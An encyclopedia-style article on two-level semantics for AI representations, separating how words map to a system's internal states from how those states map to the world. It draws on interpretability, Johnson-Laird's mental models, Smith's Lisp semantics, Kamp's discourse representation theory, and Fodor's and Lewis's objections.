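# Two-level semantics for AI representations: from words to internal models to the world

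## Words, internal models and the world: the two relations

Two-level semantics for AI representations is an approach to explaining what the internal states of an artificial intelligence (AI) system mean. It divides the connection between words and the world into two relations. The first links expressions (words, sentences or labels) to the states of an internal model, which stand in for some subject matter and which the system uses to predict, answer or act. The second links those states to what they represent in the world. In a car's navigation system, for example, the first relation links the words "you are on the High Street" to an internal state that the system uses to work out the next turn. The second links that state to a stretch of road, and the state is wrong if the car is really in the lane alongside.

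Philosophers of language often ask directly how words relate to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether the words that a language model produces can achieve "word-to-world" connections. The two-level approach adds the model's internal state as an intermediate step, because much current AI research studies internal states. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain neural networks by finding the mechanisms inside them, label internal components with words such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "positive sentiment". Such a label connects a word to an internal state. Connecting that state to the bridge itself takes a separate argument, although the label is easily read as making both connections.

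### Vocabulary

A neural network processes an input by computing one list of numbers after another, and each of these lists is an activation. Machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of activation a representation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, prefer the narrower sense usual in philosophy, in which a representation is a component of a system whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a survey of how several disciplines use the word "representation", point out that if a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, then a person's heart rate represents her excitement. They use "internal state" as a neutral term for whatever a researcher measures, before anyone has shown that it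 represents anything.

The content of a representation is what it is about, or what it represents as being the case. Philosophers call the thing that has this content the vehicle, which here is some aspect of the network's activity. Reference is narrower than content. It is the relation between a word or internal state and the particular thing or property it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* illustrates the difference with "Roger Federer" and "the most famous Swiss citizen in 2020". Even if both expressions pick out the same man, they differ in meaning. If events had gone slightly differently, someone else would have been the most famous Swiss citizen, but the name would still have picked out Federer. Internal states can differ in the same way. One state might track a particular box on a table while another tracks whichever box is leftmost. If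 the particular box is leftmost, both states pick out the same object, but they could pick out different objects if someone moves the boxes.

A truth condition is how the world must be for a sentence or an internal state to be true. A false sentence can still have a clear truth condition, as "Paris is in Spain" does. An internal state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts, and any account of content must allow for this. Grounding is whatever gives a representation its content. Philosophers distinguish a semantic theory, which assigns meanings, from a metasemantic theory, which explains why things have the meanings they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* adds that people ascribe meaning to mental representations, pictures and maps as well as to words.

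The word "model" is easy to misread in this subject because three communities use it differently. In "language model" it means a whole trained network. In "internal model" or "world model" it means something inside such a network, or inside a person, that stands in for a subject. Logicians use it for a mathematical structure relative to which sentences are true or false, such as a set of objects together with a list of which objects are to the left of which. A logician's model need not exist inside any machine or describe the actual world. A language model may or may not contain an internal model of a chessboard, and a logician can write down a structure for sentences about chess without examining the language model or any internal model it contains.

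Two other theories have similar names but different subjects. The linguists Manfred Bierwisch and Ewald Lang developed a "two-level semantics" whose levels are Semantic Form and Conceptual Structure. *Two-level Semantics* (Lang and Maienborn 2011) explains that both are levels of mental representation, so neither is the world. "Two-dimensional semantics" evaluates an expression relative to two possible worlds. For instance, one world determines who "I" refers to, and the other determines whether what that speaker said is true.

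### Two boxes and a mirrored camera

A hypothetical system has a camera that looks down on a red box and a blue box on a strip 10 units long. Its internal model consists of two numbers, which are the stored positions of the boxes measured from the left end. The system receives the sentence "the red box is left of the blue box", and its stored positions are 2 for red and 5 for blue. The sentence fits these positions because 2 is less than 5. If someone asks which box is further to the right, the system answers "the blue one". If someone adds that a green box stands to the right of the blue one, the system infers that red is left of green.

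With a normal camera, the stored numbers are the real positions. If the camera is mirrored, each real position is 10 minus the stored number.

| | Normal camera | Mirrored camera |
|---|---|---|
| Stored positions | red 2, blue 5 | red 2, blue 5 |
| Does "red is left of blue" fit them? | yes | yes |
| Real positions | red 2, blue 5 | red 8, blue 5 |
| Real arrangement | red left of blue | red right of blue |

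The sentence goes with the same internal states in both cases and licenses the same inferences. Yet those states are accurate in opposite arrangements of the boxes. (Blue happens to stand at the midpoint, where the mirror changes nothing, so an inspector who checked only the blue box would miss the difference.)

A little notation makes this exact. Let *e* be an expression, *s* a state of the internal model and *w* a condition the world might be in. *M*(*e*) is the set of internal states that *e* allows. *R*(*s*) is the set of world conditions in which *s* is accurate. *M* is the first relation and *R* is the second, and on this picture the two combine as follows:

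*e* is true in *w* if *w* lies in *R*(*s*) for some *s* in *M*(*e*).

In the example a state is a pair of numbers (*r*, *b*), the stored positions of red and blue. "The red box is left of the blue box" allows every pair in which *r* is less than *b*. So (2, 5) belongs to *M*(*e*), and so does (1, 9), but (5, 2) does not. *M*(*e*) has many members because the sentence settles the order of the boxes and leaves the distances open. *R*(*s*) is a set for a similar reason, since a state about two boxes leaves open the colour of the table and everything else. Ignoring everything but the boxes, the normal camera gives

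*R*(2, 5) = {red at 2, blue at 5}

and the mirrored camera gives

*R*(2, 5) = {red at 8, blue at 5}.

Under the normal camera, the sentence is therefore true in exactly the worlds where red is really to the left. Under the mirrored camera, whenever *r* is less than *b*, 10 − *r* is greater than 10 − *b*, so the same sentence is true in exactly the worlds where red is really to the right. The change in *R* has reversed the truth condition, even though *M* has stayed the same.

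The inferences could not have revealed this. An expression *e* licenses a second expression *f* when *f* allows every state that *e* allows, so that *M*(*e*) is contained in *M*(*f*). This definition does not involve *R*. If the containment holds, any world that makes *e* true also makes *f* true, whatever *R* is, because *f* allows the same state that makes *e* true. The system's reasoning is therefore equally sound with either camera. Mirroring changes the truth conditions only of sentences that involve direction, since it preserves distances. For example, "the boxes are three units apart" is true of positions 2 and 5 and also of positions 8 and 5.

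The formula is an idealisation and can go wrong in small ways. Suppose a stored position counts as accurate when it lies within one unit of the real one. If red is really at 5.2 and blue at 5.0, the state (4.5, 5.5) is accurate and fits the sentence "red is left of blue", so the sentence comes out true although red is slightly to the right. The tolerances therefore have to be small compared with the differences that the words mark. The formula also gives a sentence's truth condition relative to one system's states, which may differ from its truth condition in English. An English speaker standing beside the mirrored camera would correctly call the sentence false.

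The mirrored case could also be described by holding *R* fixed and calling the camera system's state false. Baker and colleagues discuss a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes and who then, at least at first, reaches left for an object on the right. Her visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, but most people would say that she misrepresents where things are, which amounts to holding *R* fixed and calling her state false. If an engineer fitted the camera's mirror overnight and the system's robotic arm now reaches for the wrong end of the strip, "false state" seems the better description. If the system has had the mirror from the start and its arm lands on the right box every time, "accurate state, different *R*" seems better. The numbers 2 and 5 do not determine which description is correct, and rival theories of what fixes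 *R* appeal to different further facts.

### The first relation on its own

Researchers can write down *M* and study it in some detail without discussing *R*. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, start from a listener, Alice, who hears a storyteller say "and then the fox jumped". Something in Alice's head, which they call the semantics box, takes in the words and outputs values for variables in her probabilistic model of the world. Alice then updates the rest of that model on those values. This is the first relation, *M*, in different terms, and it works just as well if the fox is fictional.

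In the discussion under *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a commenter divides learning a word into two stages. A child's brain first builds a model from sensory input, including a latent variable for teddy bears (a quantity she does not observe directly but infers to explain what she sees). Later, someone supplies the words "teddy bear", which attach to that existing variable. Wentworth agrees, and elsewhere in the discussion he faults semantics built on logicians' models for leaving out the real world. The complaint is fair, but the outputs of his own semantics box are also values inside Alice's model, so a further account has to connect them to real foxes.

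An internal model sometimes has nothing in the world to connect to. The essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* describes a television that shows a "squirgle", an object generated by a piece of code that ran once. A viewer can recognise the squirgle from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch on it. Her internal model helps her predict the pictures, and she can talk about the squirgle with other viewers, but no squirgle exists for the word to refer to. Good prediction and easy conversation are therefore not enough to show that an internal state has a referent in the world.

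Whether *M* is enough for meaning is disputed. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport (2002) holds that the internal point of view is enough for understanding cognition, but not for verifying that cognition corresponds to the world. Both sides need the distinction between the two relations to state their disagreement.

### "The feature for rain"

Interpretability researchers mostly report their findings as features, and Williams and colleagues note that the field uses the word for both an internal component and a property of the input. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons might encode attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Many researchers now think that networks spread each feature across many neurons, as a direction in the space of possible activations. On either view, "the rain feature" may mean the neuron or direction inside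 the network, or the rain in the input.

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model along which activations are large when the text mentions rain, and she labels it "the feature for rain". She may mean that the direction is linked to the word. If so, it should respond to "rain" wherever it occurs, including in "let's take a rain check". Or she may mean that the direction is an internal variable that stands for rain in whatever the network is computing. Then it should respond to the Spanish *llueve*, or to a sentence about guests arriving with dripping umbrellas, but not to "rain check". An intervention (a deliberate change to the activations to see the effects downstream) should also alter the network's answers about whether the streets are wet.

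The strongest reading ties the direction to the weather, so that the state is accurate only if rain is falling at the relevant place and time. Suppose the network is given "it poured in Bergen on Tuesday", but Bergen was dry that day. The word is present, the internal variable has the value for rain, and the network's answers about puddles follow from that value. The error can be detected only by checking a weather record. The internal-variable reading places a state in *M*("it is raining"), while the weather reading specifies *R* for that state. The umbrella test and the intervention are evidence about the internal-variable reading.

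A researcher also cannot determine *R* just by listing the occasions on which the direction is active. Wentworth and Petersen (2025), in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, imagine a network whose activation vector for horses is sometimes active when the input shows a cow at night. A researcher who relies on correlation will conclude that the vector has several meanings, but in their account it has one meaning and the network has made a mistake. Similarly, an image model's rain direction might become active for a lawn sprinkler seen through a window. The network has made an error if the right label is "rain" but not if it is "rain or sprinkler", and the record of activations is the same in both cases.

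## Specifying the first relation: from expressions to an internal model

To specify the first relation, a researcher says what each expression does to the internal model. This takes four steps, which the camera system and its strip of boxes can illustrate.

1. Choose the expressions. For the boxes, these could be all sentences of the form "the X box is left of the Y box".
2. Choose the internal states. The camera system uses lists of stored positions, one number for each box.
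3. Give each expression its effect on those states. "The red box is left of the blue box" eliminates every list in which red's number is not smaller than blue's.
4. Check that the right inferences follow. After "red is left of blue" and "blue is left of green", every surviving list should put red left of green. Some surviving lists should put red and green close together and others far apart, because neither sentence mentions distance.

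The choice at step 2 affects how many rules the designer has to write. If she stored the sentences themselves, she would need a rule for chaining "left of" from one pair to the next to derive anything about red and green. Positions don't need this rule because numbers already have an order. A researcher can complete all four steps without settling the second relation, because none of them involves a real box.

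### Turning sentences into layouts

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird complained that logicians had related language only to the world, and psychologists only to the mind. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1985), reviewing a collection that included his paper *Formal Semantics and Psychology*, quote him as saying that the real task is "to show how language relates to the world through the agency of the mind". In his theory, a listener can represent a description at two levels, in a propositional representation that stays close to the wording and in a mental model that is laid out like the situation described.

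Johnson-Laird (1981), in *The Form and Function of Mental Models*, gives this description of a table: the spoon is to the left of the knife, the plate is to the right of the knife, the fork is in front of the spoon, and the cup is in front of the knife. The matching layout is

```
spoon   knife   plate
fork    cup
```

Johnson-Laird had written a program that built such arrays from verbal descriptions. A simple procedure of this kind would keep a grid. Given "the plate is to the right of the knife", it would find the knife and put the plate in the next cell to the right. To check "the fork is to the left of the cup", it would find both and compare their columns. It would answer yes, although the description never gave the fork's position relative to the cup. Johnson-Laird concludes from such cases that people need not store a rule of transitivity for "left of" or "greater than", because transitivity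 emerges from the models they build using the meanings of those words.

Trouble starts if the second sentence says that the plate is to the right of the *spoon*. Now a second layout fits as well:

```
spoon   plate   knife
fork            cup
```

A grid can show only one of these at a time. Kannan Mani and Johnson-Laird tested what people do in this situation. Twenty participants heard descriptions of both kinds and judged whether a diagram fitted each one. After eight descriptions, they took an unexpected memory test, ranking four descriptions by their resemblance to what they had heard. The four were the original, a description they could have inferred from the layout, and two foils with different meanings.

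| How often participants ranked... | One layout fits | Two layouts fit |
|---|---|---|
| the original and the inferable description above both foils | 88% | 58% |
| the original above the inferable description | 68% | 88% |

People remembered the arrangement well and the wording less well when only one layout fitted the description, and the reverse when two fitted. Johnson-Laird concludes that people build a model of a determinate description, but rely on something close to the sentences when a description leaves the layout open. He says the reversal cannot be explained without at least two sorts of representation. That may be too strong, since a listener who stored extra inferred sentences might also confuse them with the originals, and a determinate description supports more such sentences. The result is still good evidence that people retain something other than the wording.

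Using a single layout also creates a problem at step 4. *M*(*e*) contains every state that the expression *e* allows, and *e* licenses *f* only if *f* allows all of them. Someone who inspects just one layout for the ambiguous description might conclude that the plate is to the right of the knife, which does not follow. Johnson-Laird's remedy is to search for counterexamples, which are other models of the premises in which the conclusion is false. In *Logical Thinking*, Johnson-Laird (1985) gives the example of university students who were told that Arthur is not related to Bill and that Bill is not related to Charles. One or two of them concluded that Arthur was not related to Charles, because they missed the model in which Arthur and Charles are, say, brothers.

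If people reason this way, problems that require more models should be harder. Johnson-Laird reports that 20 students at Teachers College, Columbia University, drew 92% of the valid conclusions from syllogisms that needed one model, 46% from those that needed two and 28% from those that needed three. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, the figures were 58%, 0% and 0%.

All of this concerns how well sentences fit a model in someone's head. Johnson-Laird distinguishes this fit from truth about reality, which he says ultimately depends on models that people build from perception. A listener who doubts the description can look at the table, form a perceptual model and compare it with the model she built from the description. But both models are internal. If she were wearing the prism glasses, a true description would not match her perceptual model, so the method also needs an account of when perception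 represents the table correctly.

### What a structure stands for and what it makes the system do

Computer programs are a cleaner case because an engineer can inspect every internal state. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1984) distinguishes three domains: the expressions a person types or reads, the structures inside the machine, and the world. He then names three relations.

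- Θ takes an expression to an internal structure.
- Φ takes an internal structure to what it designates, or stands for, in the world.
- Ψ takes an internal structure to the behaviour and further structures that it produces.

Θ corresponds to *M*, and Φ to *R*. In Smith's example, Θ maps the name "T. S. Eliot" to a token in someone's mind, and Φ maps that token to the poet. Ψ is entirely internal to the machine or the head. It covers inference and action, which step 4 of the four-step procedure tests.

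Smith applies the scheme to Lisp, a programming language that writes the operator before its arguments, so that (+ 1 2) means one plus two. Consider

(+ 1 (PROG (SETQ A 2) A))

The inner part sets the variable A to 2 and then supplies A's value, and the outer part adds 1 to it. According to Smith, a full account has to report that the structure designates the number three, which is not inside the computer; that it returns the numeral 3, which is a structure in the machine's memory; and that it changes the machine's state by setting A to the numeral 2.

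Quotation in Lisp shows why the difference between a number and a numeral matters. The expression 3 designates a number, while '3 designates the numeral, a structure in the machine's memory, just as "Paris" in quotation marks designates a word. Yet Lisp returns the numeral 3 for both. Similarly, (+ 1 '2) adds a number to a numeral, which makes no more sense than adding one to a word, but every Lisp of the time returned 3.

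Smith argues that Lisp's evaluation rule does two jobs. If a structure designates something outside the machine, the rule returns a simpler structure with the same designation. If it designates another structure, the rule returns the designated structure. So knowing what an expression evaluates to is not enough to know what it designates. Smith could make this criticism only because he had specified what the structures designate before looking at what the machine does with them. Otherwise he would have had no grounds for objecting that (+ 1 '2) returns 3.

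The two relations are distinct, but Smith doesn't think they can always be described separately. What A designates depends on whether the machine has already run (SETQ A 2), so an account of designation has to keep track of behaviour. His solution is a single function that specifies, for each structure and each state of the machine, both what the structure designates and what it does. By contrast, Smith points out in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics* (1982) that a designer can usually specify Θ without specifying designation or behaviour. He names a few exceptions, including the first versions of Smalltalk, in which the machine could not parse an expression without running the program.

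Smith also argues that a theory of natural language that puts English into an internal code has only translated it, and the code then needs its own interpretation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar complaint about procedural semantics. A linguist who explains pronouns by positing a "focus" that a conversation carries along has to say whether the focus is a structure in the listener's head or the thing under discussion. If it is a structure, she must still explain what it designates and how it affects the listener's behaviour. An interpretability researcher who uses the label "rain feature" faces the same problem.

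### A farmer, a donkey and a world of three individuals

Discourse representation theory, which the philosopher and linguist Hans Kamp published in 1981, fully specifies both relations. Groenendijk and Stokhof describe it as an attempt to combine the logicians' semantics with ideas from procedural semantics in artificial intelligence. Its standard puzzles involve pronouns, as in "A farmer owns a donkey. He feeds it."

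A logician who translates one sentence at a time has trouble linking pronouns to earlier sentences. "A farmer owns a donkey" becomes "there are an *x* and a *y* such that *x* is a farmer, *y* is a donkey and *x* owns *y*". The scope of "there are" ends with the sentence, so *x* and *y* are no longer available as referents for "he" and "it" when the next sentence is "he feeds it".

Kamp's theory instead builds an intermediate structure that stays open from one sentence to the next. It contains discourse referents, which are placeholders for the things under discussion, and conditions on them. The phrase "a farmer" adds a referent *x* and the condition that *x* is a farmer. "A donkey" does the same with *y*, and the verb adds the condition that *x* owns *y*. In the second sentence, each pronoun adds a new referent and links it to one already present. The result is

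```
referents:   x, y, u, v
conditions:  farmer(x)
             donkey(y)
             owns(x, y)
             u = x
             v = y
             feeds(u, v)
```

This completes the first relation for the two sentences. The effect of "he feeds it" depends on what the structure already contains, so the rule takes the current structure and the new sentence and returns an updated structure. Some expressions also make referents unavailable to later pronouns. After "Tom does not own a donkey", a speaker cannot normally continue with "he feeds it". The theory predicts this by placing the donkey's referent in a separate compartment under the negation.

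A world that contains only a farmer, Tom, and two donkeys, Bess and Dot, illustrates the second relation. Tom owns both donkeys but feeds only Dot. The structure is true in this world if someone can match its referents to individuals so that every condition holds. Since Tom is the only farmer, *x* has to be Tom. Matching *y* to Bess satisfies every condition except the one about feeding. Matching *y* to Dot satisfies them all, so the two sentences are true.

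Now suppose that Tom owns only Bess and still feeds only Dot. Bess fails the feeding condition and Dot fails the ownership condition, so no matching works and the sentences are false. If we checked each sentence separately, reading "he feeds it" as "someone feeds something", both would wrongly come out true, because Tom owns a donkey and feeds something. The links *u* = *x* and *v* = *y* prevent this by requiring the same owner and the same donkey in both sentences.

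The same machinery handles "every farmer who owns a donkey feeds it". The theory puts "a farmer owns a donkey" in one compartment and "he feeds it" in another, and requires that *every* matching that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. In the world where Tom owns both donkeys, the matching with Bess satisfies only the first, so this sentence is false, although "A farmer owns a donkey. He feeds it" is true.

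In the earlier notation, *M* maps the discourse to the structure, and *R* maps the structure to all the worlds in which some matching succeeds. But the "world" here is a logician's model, made up of three names and a list of who is a farmer, who is a donkey, who owns whom and who feeds whom. If someone lists Dot as a mule, the result for the first world changes from true to false, while the structure stays the same. The theory doesn't explain how the condition "donkey" came to apply to donkeys.

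### The semantics box

Johnson-Laird's layouts and Kamp's structures record what a description settles but don't assign probabilities to what it leaves open. A Bayesian account does, by treating the internal model as a probability distribution over ways the world might be. In the research proposal *Grounding Lexical Meaning in Core Cognition*, Goodman (2012) represents a listener's concepts as a short program that generates possible worlds. For a tug-of-war, the program draws each person's strength at random from a bell curve and keeps it fixed across matches. In any match, each person has a 30% chance of being lazy and pulling at half strength, and the team with the greater total pull wins.

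A listener then hears that Bob beat Jim. She can update her beliefs by running the program many times, discarding the runs in which the sentence is false, and looking at Bob's strength in the rest. His strength will tend to be higher than before, though some of these runs will contain a weak Bob and a lazy Jim. Each word has an entry in a lexicon that refers to concepts in the program, and the meaning of a sentence comes from combining these entries according to its grammatical structure.

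Goodman reports a correlation of 0.98 between the model's estimates of a player's strength and the judgements of people who saw match results. This supports the tug-of-war concepts more than the lexicon, because participants judged strength from match results and did not have to interpret the adjective "strong". Goodman also notes that "Bob is strong" has no fixed link to Bob's underlying strength, because the standard for counting as strong shifts with context.

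Goodman writes the concepts and the lexicon by hand. Wentworth and Lorell describe a "semantics box" that turns a sentence into values for variables in the listener's model, and they ask which variables words can attach to. They start from the observation that children learn a new word from a few examples, and sometimes from one.

Suppose a child's visual input is a picture made of one million bits, and "cow" could in principle mean any way of sorting pictures into two groups. There are *N* = 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, a number with more than 300,000 digits (the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80). There are 2^*N* ways to sort them, so singling out one takes *N* bits of information, and a label of "cow" or "not cow" supplies at most one bit. A child who treated every sorting as equally likely would therefore need a label for every possible picture, because she could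 infer nothing about the next picture from the labels she had already seen. Since children do learn words, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the set of candidate meanings is exponentially smaller than the set of all variables that a child's model could define.

A commenter on their essay objected that this does not follow. Suppose Alice has to find Bob somewhere in the galaxy, and Bob can send her only a few words. If both come from Earth, "the moon" may be enough, because Alice knows which moon he probably means and which place on it is habitable. Bob could be anywhere, but few places are likely. Likewise, there could be a huge number of candidate meanings, provided that adults and children expect the same few. Wentworth accepted the point and now claimed only that the set of candidates with significant prior probability is small. The argument from children supports only this weaker claim,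 which still rules out a child who starts with no expectations.

Wentworth and Lorell's first guess is that the candidates are clusters. A child who has already sorted similar things into groups needs only about one labelled example per group. They then sketch a richer version for rigid objects. A teacup's particles keep the same relative positions as it moves, so a model can replace thousands of separate paths with one shape and one trajectory. Nouns such as "teacup" could then attach to clusters of shapes, and verbs such as "fall" to clusters of trajectories. They call the sketch handwavy and do not specify which features make two shapes similar. They also want the variables to match across different people's models, and they use a mathematical tool they call natural latents for this.

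Steven Byrnes, the commenter with the teddy-bear example, thinks instead that building the variables is the hard stage and attaching words to them is easy. He and Wentworth disagreed about whether anyone can describe the variables in advance. Byrnes doubts they have any better description than "whatever the human brain's learning algorithm produces". One of his examples is salience. Someone who was once attacked by a squirrel may think about squirrel attacks far more than other people do. Wentworth praised the examples but found some more convincing than others. If Byrnes is right, a researcher cannot complete step 2 from theory alone and has to look inside the particular system.

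Abram Demski raised the more basic question of why the box could not simply return the sentence. The box should not add information, so Alice could in principle put its output into words. Each sentence could then serve as its own variable, with value 1 if true and 0 if false. Demski said the proposal felt trivial even to him, and asked which of Wentworth and Lorell's requirements it failed.

Wentworth replied with the example of a toddler who sees someone point at a cow and say "cow". The toddler then points at a different cow, asks "cow?", and is right. A box that returns the word "cow" does not explain how she recognized the second cow. In a separate exchange, about how much of the box a listener learns from data other than language, Demski said he was claiming only that sentences can represent what the box puts out, not that thoughts consist of sentences. That seems correct, but Wentworth's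 example still holds. To explain how the toddler recognized the second cow, the word has to attach to a state that the sight of a cow also produces. This adds to step 2 the condition that the internal states should be ones the system already uses for something besides language.

Two further objections concern what goes into the box. If Carol shouts "Ball!", she has said nothing true or false, so Alice has no statement to update on. Goodman's lexicon avoids this problem by specifying what each word contributes to a sentence's meaning, and Wentworth and Lorell hope to build sentence meanings from word meanings in some similar way. The other objection is that the box must separate literal content from everything else a listener infers. "You left the door open" may lead Alice to conclude that she should close it, but that is not part of the sentence's literal meaning. Wentworth and Lorell assume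 a listener who takes everything literally, which relies on this distinction without explaining how to draw it.

### What the designer has to supply

Each of these systems relies on something that its rules do not provide. In Johnson-Laird's, much of this is background knowledge. In an example from *Logical Thinking*, a murderer stabs someone in a cinema during an afternoon showing of *Bambi*, and a suspect was on a train to Edinburgh throughout that afternoon. Readers infer at once that the suspect is innocent. A program that built models from these sentences would reach the same conclusion only if its designer had also encoded the fact that trains to Edinburgh have no cinemas on board and do not pass through any.

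Smith's account of Lisp depends on human understanding. He holds that a numeral stands for a number because people understand it that way, and he describes his analysis as an empirical claim about programmers' minds. He sets aside sensors and robotic arms, so everything that passes between person and machine is an expression. A system with a camera and an arm has other connections to the world, and his account leaves open what difference they make. Kamp's theory depends instead on the list of farmers and donkeys, which the semanticist stipulates.

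Wentworth and Lorell assume that different agents share a notion of which things are near which others in space and time, and they build shapes and trajectories from that. One commenter questioned whether a system that only predicts its own sensory input would end up with such a shared picture. Two people in the same room see it from different angles, and either could in principle predict her own view without describing the room in a way that is independent of viewpoint. Perhaps people form such descriptions because they have to talk to one another. If so, language helps shape the variables that human words attach to, and a system that learned without needing to communicate might lack those variables.

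## Whether the first relation alone counts as meaning

Johnson-Laird's program could build a layout of a table and answer questions about it without any link to a real table. Systems like this suggest two claims that are easy to confuse. *Separability* is the claim that a researcher can specify the first relation without specifying the second. *Sufficiency* is the claim that specifying the first relation is enough to say what the expressions mean. The systems described so far support separability but don't settle whether sufficiency is true. Jerry Fodor accepted separability but rejected sufficiency. He defended a psychology that ignores the outside world, but attacked computer scientists who thought such a theory could explain meaning.

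### Psychology from the inside

Fodor called his approach "methodological solipsism" in a 1980 paper that Haugeland (1981) reprinted in *Mind Design*. Solipsism is the view that nothing exists outside one's own mind, but *Methodological solipsism reconsidered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1985) describes Fodor's version as "methodological, not ontological". The psychologist assumes that the world exists but leaves it out when explaining what a mind does next.

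Fodor argues from the view that thinking is computation. A computer operates on the shapes of its symbols and has no access to what they refer to or whether they are true. He compares the senses to "oracles" that write on a computer's memory tape. If an accurate sense organ and a deceitful demon at a typewriter write the same symbols, the same processing follows, so the symbols and the rules are enough to explain it.

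A machine limited in this way can still reason well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, Alan Turing showed how to build a device that transforms symbols by their form alone while respecting their meanings. Given "if John ran, then Mary swam" and "John ran", the device can produce "Mary swam" by matching the shapes of the symbols. If the two inputs are true, so is the output, even though the device has no access to what the sentences mean.

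Fodor accepts that this approach limits what psychology can study. Nobody can know something false, so whether a person knows that it is raining depends partly on the weather. A psychology restricted to internal states can therefore study her belief but not her knowledge. It also can't study seeing, since nobody can see what isn't there. It has to treat Macbeth, when he hallucinates a dagger, as being in the same state he would be in if the dagger were real.

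Fodor's paper discusses an AI program by Terry Winograd that could talk about a set of blocks, plan how to arrange them and report where they were. The blocks didn't exist, but Winograd had set up the machine's memory as it would have been if there were blocks to perceive. Fodor says that all the program's beliefs are therefore false, and that the machine is a computer that dreams it is a robot. But the program's states might instead stand for the simulated blocks, which are records in the machine's memory, and then most of those states are true. The program runs the same way under either interpretation, so the example supports separability even if Fodor's is wrong.

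Hartry Field made a similar division in *Mental Representation* (1978). Suppose Ann believes that the shop is shut. Field breaks this into two facts. Ann stands in a certain relation, which he writes as believing*, to a sentence in her head, and that sentence means that the shop is shut. In general,

*x* believes that *p* if there is an inner sentence *S* such that *x* believes* *S*, and *S* means that *p*.

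Whether Ann believes* a sentence depends on how she stores and uses it. For example, believing* it might lead her to stay at home when she would otherwise go out for milk. A psychologist can study this without knowing what makes the sentence mean that the shop is shut. But being able to study believing* separately doesn't show that it is enough for meaning, because the clause in Field's definition about what *S* means still needs an explanation.

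Wentworth and Lorell's squirgle, an object that exists only in a computer-generated video, illustrates how the two relations can be separated. According to *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a viewer can distinguish a change in the squirgle from a change in her beliefs about it. If she notices a feathery patch and finds that earlier images also show it, only her beliefs have changed. If the squirgle looks different in the earlier images, the squirgle itself has changed. If half the screen turns blue, she will suspect a fault in the television. She can therefore be wrong about the squirgle and correct herself, although the only real things she sees are lights on a screen.

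The viewer is still connected to the world, because her expectations can fail when a real screen shows something else. A commenter on the essay makes a related point about Harry Potter, whose recurrence across books and films is hard to explain without an author who physically exists. So the viewer's case shows that learning can go on as usual when the apparent referent is missing, but not that an internal model can be corrected without any connection to the world.

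### Translation and truth conditions

The best-known objection to counting the first relation alone as meaning comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Some linguists of the 1960s gave the meaning of a sentence by translating it into "semantic markers", symbols in an artificial vocabulary. "Bachelor" might become the markers for human, male, adult and unmarried. In *General Semantics*, Lewis (1970) calls this vocabulary "Markerese" and objects that a person could know the Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing the conditions under which the sentence is true. He adds that a translation into Latin might serve just as well.

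The objection has two premises. The first, that a person can know a translation without knowing a truth condition, is clearly right. Someone who speaks neither German nor Finnish can learn from a phrasebook that a German sentence translates a Finnish one, and still have no idea what would make either one true. The second, that an account of meaning has to include truth conditions, is disputed. Ramchand (2019) describes the linguist Paul Pietroski's case for abandoning truth-based theories of meaning altogether. On this view, people use language to say things about the world, but what they memorise when they learn a word need not be a contribution to truth conditions. If Pietroski is right, Lewis has shown that translation leaves truth unexplained, but not that it leaves linguistic meaning unexplained.

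Ray Jackendoff, another linguist, goes further and rejects referential semantics. He argues, among other things, that reference would be a case of intentionality (the "aboutness" of mental states), and that nobody can make scientific sense of intentionality. Gross (2007), in *Reply to Jackendoff*, restates and defends his own criticism of this argument. If Jackendoff's argument were sound, it would count against any account of the second relation, for people as well as machines.

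Another reply to Lewis is that he is translating too, since, as Rapaport argues, theories of truth connect a language to a model of the world, and we can describe the model only in another language. But stating a truth condition differs from giving a translation. A person can accept "'Es schneit' translates as 'It is snowing'" without understanding either sentence, because it only relates two strings of words. "'Es schneit' is true if it is snowing" relates the German sentence to the weather, and she has to understand the English words to learn this. Lewis is right that the second statement contains something the first leaves out.

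Lewis doesn't say what makes a truth condition the right one, though. He separates describing possible languages, which pair symbols with aspects of the world, from describing the psychological and social facts that make one of those languages the language of a particular population. *General Semantics* deals almost entirely with the first task. For the camera system, Lewis's method would let us write down one language for the normal camera and another for the mirrored one, but we would need further facts to choose between them.

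Fodor made a related objection to procedural semantics in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes the paper's target as AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semanticists compared understanding a sentence to compiling a program, that is, translating it into machine code that a computer can run. Fodor asked what the machine code is about. Its instructions are for operations such as fetching a number from one memory address and storing it at another. If the compiled version gives the meaning of "the kettle is boiling", the sentence seems to be about memory addresses, which it isn't. Saying that one of the addresses stands for the kettle adds an interpretation that the compiler didn't supply. Fodor pointed out that a machine simulating a war and a machine playing chess could go through exactly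 the same states.

Fodor moves too quickly from what the code makes the machine do to what the code is about. Smith's analysis of Lisp distinguishes the two, since an expression can stand for a number while the machine handles only numerals. Compiled code could likewise act on addresses and stand for kettles. The rest of Fodor's argument still holds, because this distinction doesn't explain why the code stands for a kettle and not a chess piece.

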